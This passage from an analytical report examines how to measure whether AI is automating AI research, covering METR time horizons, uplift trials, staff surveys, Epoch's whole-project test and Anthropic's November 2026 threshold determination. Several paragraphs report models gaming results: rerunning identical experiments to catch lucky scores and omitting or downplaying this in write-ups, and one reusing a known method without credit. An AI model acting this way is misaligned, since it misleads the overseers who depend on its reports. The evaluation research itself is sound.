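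Revenue is a late warning about a particular model because the model has its abilities before ordinary customers pay for them. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview about two months before the public could buy a model of that class, and OpenAI disclosed its concern about Astra almost four weeks before releasing it. Once sales begin, they are counted together with revenue from older models and harmless uses, so the total does not show what the new model can do.

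A developer might also use its best model only for its own research. Suppose a company earns $30 billion a year from 70,000 chips that serve customers, then moves half of those chips to an unreleased model that designs better models. Its revenue could fall to $15 billion while its most dangerous system runs at full capacity. Evidence about such a model has to come from inside the company, where researchers can measure how well it does their work and how much faster they get results with it.

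## AI research tasks and developer trials

A model that can do AI research can help build its successor, which may then be better at AI research. A developer in this loop could reach every other dangerous capability sooner than planned. If a model is six months from some threshold at the present pace and the pace doubles, the developer has only three months to prepare. Anthropic wants its threshold for automated research to trigger early in the loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

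A model can reach that threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Or AI could dramatically speed up progress, for example by doubling its pace. Before anyone tried to measure that pace directly, developers and outside evaluators relied on set research tasks, trials with programmers, and staff opinions.

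### Research tasks against the clock

In November 2024, Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published *RE-Bench*, which compared models with people on seven research engineering problems. These included speeding up a small program that runs on a graphics chip, repairing a damaged language model, using small experiments to predict the best use of a large training budget, and building a language model without some standard mathematical operations. On each problem, the starting solution scored 0 and a strong reference solution scored 1.

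The researchers recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The experts improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. The best agents, built on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

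Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they led early, but they gained less from extra time. A developer that set a two-hour limit would therefore have concluded that its model was better than human experts, while one that allowed 32 hours would have concluded that the experts were better. These scores are now out of date, but the choice of time limit still matters for any test that compares models with people.

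Anthropic used a similar set of tasks to rule out dangerous research ability. It expressed the pass marks as hours of human effort, so a model that failed an eight-hour task probably could not do most of a researcher's job. The table shows results for the tasks that could still tell recent models apart:

| Task | Highest pass mark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a graphics-chip program | 300 times faster (40 hours) | 190 | 399 | 449 |
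| Forecast a time series (lower is better) | Error below 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.68 |
| Speed up the training of a language model | 4 times faster (4–8 hours) | 34 | 52 | 69 |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | Score above 12 (4 hours) | 21 | 31 | 31 |
| Write a compiler for a new language | 90% of complex tests (40 hours) | 66% | 77% | 81% |

Only the compiler task still had a pass mark that none of these models had met. In April 2026 Anthropic said the task set no longer provided evidence that its models fell short of the threshold, and by July it was reporting the scores only for comparison.

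Even before the set saturated, its results depended heavily on elicitation. Opus 4.6 reached its 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427-fold. Anthropic equated a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human effort and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours, so changing the scaffold moved the model from below the eight-hour level to well above the 40-hour level.

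### How to calculate a time horizon

A set of tasks with fixed pass marks cannot measure further progress once models meet them all. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, a scale with no fixed upper limit. METR had noticed that agents often fail because they cannot string many actions together, even when they have the skills for each one. The time a task takes humans is a rough measure of how many actions it requires, and it predicted models' success well.

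METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs in all.
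3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is a logistic one, which falls smoothly from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, since 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

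A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and a model's chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

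The human times also come from people new to the task. Someone who knew the project would often be faster, so a two-hour horizon may correspond to much less than two hours of an experienced employee's work. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they can be scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

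### The trend and its error bars

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Growth has been faster since 2024, though how much faster depends on which tasks are used to measure it. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth in a year from about tenfold to about 17-fold. The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours, although the model had not changed.

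METR's estimates for single models are even less certain. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the estimates are noisy because there are too few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses.

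A few results can move the estimate because there are few tasks at the relevant length. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks in one important range of task lengths, so solving one more raises the success rate there by about 7 percentage points. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. A point above that level shows that a model is very capable, but not how much more capable it is than its predecessor.

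In November, after adding much longer tasks, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

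Longer tasks restore the scale's range, but timing people on them takes a lot of skilled work. If METR wanted three human times for each of 50 tasks of 40 hours each, it would need 6,000 hours, or about three years of work for one person. It can add tasks sooner by estimating the times, but then the horizon depends partly on experts' guesses.

Some research also has no answer that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A low score on such a task is informative, but marking takes up evaluators' time, and they may disagree about what is good.

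### A fixed horizon as a trigger

One critic of OpenAI's policy proposed that the company halt once an independent body measures a horizon above two months. Two months, counted as eight 40-hour weeks, is 320 hours, or three doublings from one working week. A developer at the one-week level would have about 11 months to prepare if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about nine months if it doubles every 89 days.

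The measurement error is larger than that warning time. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than a 12-fold range, or 3.6 doublings, which is about 13 months of progress at the slower of these rates. The policy would therefore have to specify which part of the interval to compare with the alert level. If a developer had set an alert at 40 hours and had to act whenever it could not rule out that level, it would have acted on Opus 4.6 in February 2026, because the interval reached 66 hours. It would have waited for a later model if it had used the best estimate, which was 12 hours.

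Forecasts do not remove the problem. In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours, or one working week. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative, so a developer that had timed its safeguards to the 24-hour prediction would have been late.

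METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model and does not measure every important one, so a binding trigger would need an evaluator with guaranteed access before release. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction changed earlier results. A policy would need a rule for a model that crosses the trigger only because of a new task set or a correction.

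Still, a time horizon works well as an alert threshold. It has risen for years, each doubling is easy to see, and an outside group can measure it. It is much weaker as a trigger for a complete halt, because the decision would depend on a few long software tasks whose difficulty is partly a guess.

### Programmers with and without AI

A time horizon describes what a model does alone. METR's uplift study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models make people faster. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Each programmer therefore worked both with and without AI, which removes much of the effect of differences in skill.

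The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial covered a small group working on code they already understood, where an assistant has least to add, and the AI models they used are long out of date. The gap between belief and result is still a reason not to rely only on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

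METR then started a follow-up with newer models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that these models do speed programmers up materially, but that the trial method has become unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part or withheld some tasks because they expected AI to make the work faster and did not want to risk having to work without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Five take four hours without AI and one hour with it, and the other five take two hours either way. AI halves the total from 30 hours to 15. If the programmer keeps the first five out of the trial, the researchers will find no effect at all. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it happens after the programmer has chosen which tasks to submit. (The laboratory trial in biology avoided the problem by setting every participant the same tasks.)

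Programmers had also begun to run several agents at once. Someone who takes 90 minutes per task without AI might supervise three agents that all finish after two hours. A trial that times single tasks would show each one taking a third longer with AI, even though the programmer completes more than twice as many per hour.

METR thinks selection error probably made the speed-up look smaller in its raw data than it really was, but the size of the error is unclear. The result is therefore of little use for judging whether AI has reached a threshold such as a doubling of pace. Researchers could pay programmers enough to give up AI for every task over several weeks, and count finished work instead of time per task. But as AI becomes more useful, this would cost more, and it would be harder to find programmers who still work in a typical way without AI.

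### Asking the staff

As its research tasks saturated, Anthropic asked 18 of its own employees whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could. Four thought there was at least an even chance that it could after three months of work on its scaffold. The respondents listed weaknesses such as managing a vague task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking results.

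Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. Such discussions can clear up misunderstood questions, but they would bias the result if the company held them only with people who had given worrying answers, because some reassuring answers may also rest on misunderstandings.

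Anthropic had earlier used such a survey in the February 2026 risk report that covered Opus 4.6, and METR published a critique of it in May. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

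The 2025 trial illustrates that last difficulty. Those programmers misjudged the effect of AI on work they had just finished, whereas Anthropic's staff had to judge a whole job that no model had yet done. The programmers overrated AI, and if researchers do the same, a survey in which few say "yes" is somewhat reassuring. But nobody knows whether people err in the same direction on the harder question. Employees may also hesitate to say that a model can do a colleague's job, or may judge it by how they use it themselves.

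A larger sample would fix only some of this. With one "yes" out of 18, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such staff who would say "yes" runs from about 0.1% to 27%. Asking 500 people would narrow the interval, but they could still share a mistaken impression. It might be better to ask staff about specific work, such as how long their last three experiments took and which parts the model did, and then check some of the answers against records.

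METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked a large speed-up in research that might come before full automation.

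For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied chiefly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going, rather than on the survey. Anthropic concedes that the basis for this judgement is hard to explain to outsiders, because the model does so well on any task defined precisely enough to be a formal test. The company therefore published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own software interface worked, when a single test would have settled the question.

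In another example, the model finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded an outlier as a new best result. Failures like this show what a researcher would have to watch for. But Anthropic selected the examples, and a list of failures doesn't show how often the model succeeded.

### Whole research projects

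A more direct test is to give an agent a research problem and let it run the whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Epoch AI chose a recent paper by human researchers that introduced a training method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

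Neither model's method came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared results after similar training times and left out improvements that did not come from the method, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied known techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

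Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, much as Mythos Preview had done at Anthropic. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Anyone who graded the project by its final report would have overrated both models. Having to check every result also reduces the time such an agent saves.

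The paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after some poor results. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out are bottlenecks. A test of this kind goes out of date quickly, because each new model may have been trained on the answer. Evaluators must then find a new paper that is recent, important and cheap enough to repeat.

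The comparison is demanding because journals and conferences mostly publish ideas that worked, so the human result is a success picked from many attempts. A capable human team with the same problem and 3,000 hours of chip time might also have found nothing. Epoch AI would need to give people the same assignment to learn whether models are worse than researchers, and by how much. One paper is also a very small sample of research.

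### From a solved task to faster research

A set task comes with a question worth answering, a starting point and a way to tell whether the answer is good. Researchers have to supply these themselves, and most of the failures in the 2026 tests came from doing this badly: models chose weak ideas, misread noise as progress, or designed evaluations that nobody wanted. High scores on set tasks show that a model can do much of the engineering once a person has framed the problem, but not that it could choose the problem.

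Data from real work support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons implied by benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released about research inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios mean little, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from an index of general ability and the companies did not choose their tasks the way METR does, but a difference this large is still hard to explain by method alone.

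Models that fail at whole projects may still speed up research. Anthropic argues that a dramatic speed-up without broad replacement of senior researchers is unlikely, because so many talented people and so much computing power already go into improving models. In its view, such a speed-up would require extreme ability in some central part of the work, which staff would probably notice. This expectation is reasonable, but it rests on the same kind of informal observation as the rest of the company's case.

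METR's objection about partial automation has since become stronger. A person can choose the question, reject the bad ideas and leave the agents to run the experiments, and a test of unaided agents would miss the time this saves. In November 2026, a month after Epoch AI published its negative result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's progress directly. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

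## The speed of AI progress as a threshold

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. It based this on a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which makes the declaration the clearest case so far of a developer saying it has met an outcome threshold. Anthropic did not claim that any model could replace its researchers, which is the other way to meet the threshold under its policy.

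### How Anthropic reworded the threshold

In March 2025 Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which combines growth in training compute with improvements in algorithms. The lower level described a job, so Anthropic could look for evidence in research tasks and in its employees' opinions of the model.

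To meet the threshold in the rewritten policy of February 2026, AI would have to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noted that this could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the improvement in capabilities.

Researchers' productivity can rise much more than the speed of AI progress. A researcher who finishes two weeks of work in one has doubled in productivity, but the company's models may improve only slightly faster, because experiments still wait for chips and part of the progress comes from larger training runs. In an informal poll that April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. If the threshold had measured productivity instead of the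 speed of progress, the company would have had to treat it as met or explain why it did not believe its own staff.

The version in force since July 2026 keeps both routes. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the conditions for the one based on pace:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace.
- The baseline takes in both the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
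- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's threshold is easier to reach than OpenAI's lagging indicator because Anthropic can act when it expects a twofold pace of progress, while OpenAI's indicator requires a fivefold pace that has already lasted several months. Anthropic still needs a way to measure how fast AI is improving.

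### Turning benchmark scores into a speed

No single benchmark can track the speed of AI progress for long, since models saturate most benchmarks within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by assigning each one a difficulty and each model an ability, using the values that best fit all the scores. Hard new benchmarks can then replace saturated ones on the same scale. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models.

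To measure the speed of progress, an analyst plots each model's index score against its date, picks a date at which the trend may have changed, and fits one straight line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it. The slope of each line is the speed in points per year. Dividing the second slope by the first gives the acceleration.

The choice of date matters a great deal when there are few models. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the result for two choices:

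| Model at which the trend changes | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the second ratio depends almost entirely on one unusually strong model. By autumn, more models had come out after the break, and the estimate was less sensitive to any one of them.

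A ratio of slopes shows whether a company has met the policy's definition only because the old trend was close to a straight line. At the old rate of 15 points a year, a gain of 30 points took two years, so a company that gains 30 points in one year has met the definition. But the points have no natural meaning. A different assumption about how hard the benchmarks are would stretch some parts of the scale more than others, which would change the ratio even if every model's answers stayed the same.

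### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. As Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests for data.

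METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

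The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Changing that assumption produces the wider range in the second row, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The public evidence is therefore compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling, so the interval alone makes the result look more certain than it is.

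Mowshowitz notes that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. Those models also made it harder to argue that Mythos Preview had been a single lucky jump, because later models kept up the faster pace. An outsider who followed only public releases would have had neither the higher estimate nor the evidence that the faster pace was lasting.

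METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

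Most of this help went to human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs that it could. One researcher said that some ideas used to go untested because each took a day or two to program, but that researchers now try many more with AI's help. Epoch AI tested agents working without human help and found that two models could not invent a competitive training method, but this test would not have detected the help AI gives researchers.

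### From "not yet" to a determination

In a risk report published on August 14 and covering February to July, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the rating had "noticeably less conviction" behind it than before because the company's best research tasks had saturated. The public version of the report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

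The private report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure the pace of progress to within 2%, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the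 models had not crossed it.

When the best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, the result depends on whether the developer has to prove that the threshold has been reached or that it hasn't. Anthropic applied its biology safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. By that standard, the acceleration that Anthropic considered plausible in August would have been enough to treat the threshold as reached. Instead, the company waited three more months, during which it filed to sell shares to the public and had to describe the same risk to investors.

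| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR published |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Risk report: research is faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | First share filing: Anthropic may notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| November 2 | First amendment: this has happened before, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's assessment of the acceleration and its review of the August report |
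| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2: this model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment: Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two entries can both be true, because the system card concerns one model and the amendment concerns the company's overall direction. Anthropic wrote that it had based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only Anthropic's safety publications could have missed it.

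### Acting on progress that has not happened yet

A trend on a capability index is a lagging indicator for several reasons. The research that produces a model takes place months before anyone can test it. A single strong model may be a fluke, so analysts need a few more before they can fit a new line. A change in slope also takes time to stand out. If the pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, then after two months the models are only 2.5 points above the old line. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) infers from METR's graph that early and later versions of the same model can differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, so an excess of 2.5 points would be hard to recognise as a new trend.

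In its spring review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) recommended that the company report other kinds of evidence that would serve as more leading indicators. Anthropic conceded in its own filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

The words "or expect" in the July policy let Anthropic count models that do not exist yet. Suppose the old trend was 15 points a year and Anthropic's models have gained 28.5 points in the twelve months since the break. The ratio is 1.9, just short of the threshold of 2. If Anthropic expects a model three months from now to score another 10 points higher, the gain becomes 38.5 points in 15 months, or 30.8 points a year, and the ratio passes 2 before anyone has tested that model.

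This is a sensible way to use a slow measure. If Anthropic had required an observed doubling, its researchers might have spent the winter working with an even stronger model while the evidence accumulated. A false alarm would do little harm by comparison, since crossing the threshold mainly leads to more monitoring and reporting.

But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not describe publicly. A company could also use the same wording to delay, by predicting less acceleration than its evidence suggests, and outsiders would find it just as hard to object.

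The record of forecasts on this subject is also discouraging. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer could make its expectations easier to judge by publishing a predicted range for its next model's index score, sealed until release if necessary, and comparing it with the result.

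The determination has had modest consequences so far. Anthropic's policy describes an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats from people and from the models. Anthropic also plans more ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. It says it cannot commit to following the policy's stricter, industry-wide recommendations on its own. In the November 10 amendment, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

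On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). The pause is a much stronger step than those in the policy's plans. But it doesn't by itself slow the research, because the acceleration comes from models that Anthropic's own staff use.

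### How much faster researchers would have to work

To double the pace of progress, AI must speed up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much, working backwards from METR's result. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.)

Cotra starts from the premise that a model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Training compute has kept growing at about its old rate, so better algorithms must supply all of the extra speed. Suppose that compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total to four units would then require three from algorithms, three times as many as before. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the progress, they would need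 to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need chips to try out their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If the supply of chips for experiments does not change, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes 2² = 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times, which gives her range of 4 to 9.

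Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the past, hiring and growth in compute made up for the increasing difficulty. After several months at the higher pace, the remaining ideas are harder than they would have been, and Cotra thinks the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold. She describes this as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would not achieve this, because ten people do not do ten times as much useful work per hour as one.

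The result depends heavily on how much weight labour has in the formula. Cotra gives it half. The table shows other weights:

| Weight of labour | Labour speed-up needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

Anthropic was nearer the bottom of this table in April. After its staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, it estimated that doubling overall progress through such gains would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Others doubted that even the fourfold gain was real. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic would do as well without AI if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a speed-up of that size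 very unlikely.

By October, employees who answered informal polls with emoji reactions put the gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold on average. Cotra finds this a surprisingly good match for her tenfold figure, but the polls support it only weakly. METR treats them as very loose evidence, and the programmers in its 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. On Anthropic's assumptions from April, a twelvefold gain would also be too small to double the pace of AI progress, so something else would have to explain much of the acceleration.

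A third estimate is based on the amount of computer code produced. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, the gain in output could be tenfold, or it could be far too small to double the pace of AI progress.

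Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it cannot be evidence that AI did so, but it can test whether the estimates are consistent with each other. If the true acceleration were 1.4 times, as in METR's analysis of all developers, algorithms would need to improve about 1.8 times as fast under the equal split above, and labour would need to speed up only 3.2 times. A tenfold gain in labour would then be inconsistent with the acceleration.

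### Other explanations for the faster trend

The most serious challenge is that AI coding agents may not have caused Anthropic's break. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar break in mid-to-late 2024. Their rate of improvement on the public index roughly doubled when OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Nobody credited coding agents with that break, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled about a year later, perhaps because it adopted the same method later.

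METR accepts that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but thinks AI is now the main reason the faster pace has continued. Anthropic took a similar view in August. It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but considered its models a key factor in keeping the trend going. In this account, reasoning training started the speed-up, and AI help then kept progress from returning to the old rate.

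That may be right, but the public data are not enough to confirm it. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's faster pace also lasted after its break, without much help from agents, so a lasting speedup alone does not show which explanation is right. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. The policy requires only that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the evidence meets that standard.

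The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. This could explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, although METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The July policy partly guards against an unusually slow baseline by taking account of the fastest extended progress without AI. Requiring an industry-wide baseline instead would reduce the effect of a developer's own slow years, but a company that was only catching up could still appear to accelerate.

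The shape of the trend also matters. dprkay found that a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the data quite well. If the jump was worth five points and the old pace was 15 points a year, the models would gain about 29 points in the first year, almost exactly double the old pace, and 24 in the second year without another jump. Anthropic's requirement that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration would matter here, because a jump that doesn't repeat could meet the numerical test for one year and then fail it.

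METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the link to wider abilities is uncertain. That link can be weak. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch AI's public index but 17 points apart on its employees' work. A company's models could therefore improve twice as fast on the index while improving more slowly at choosing what to research, the ability that would determine how far AI could continue the loop without people.

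But much of AI research is well-specified work, such as programming an experiment or speeding up a training run, and progress there can feed back into better models even if judgement lags behind. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling already counts against the sceptical view that a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent extra research labour from having much effect. The doubling does not show that such a shortage won't arise later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis.

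### Evidence the public cannot see

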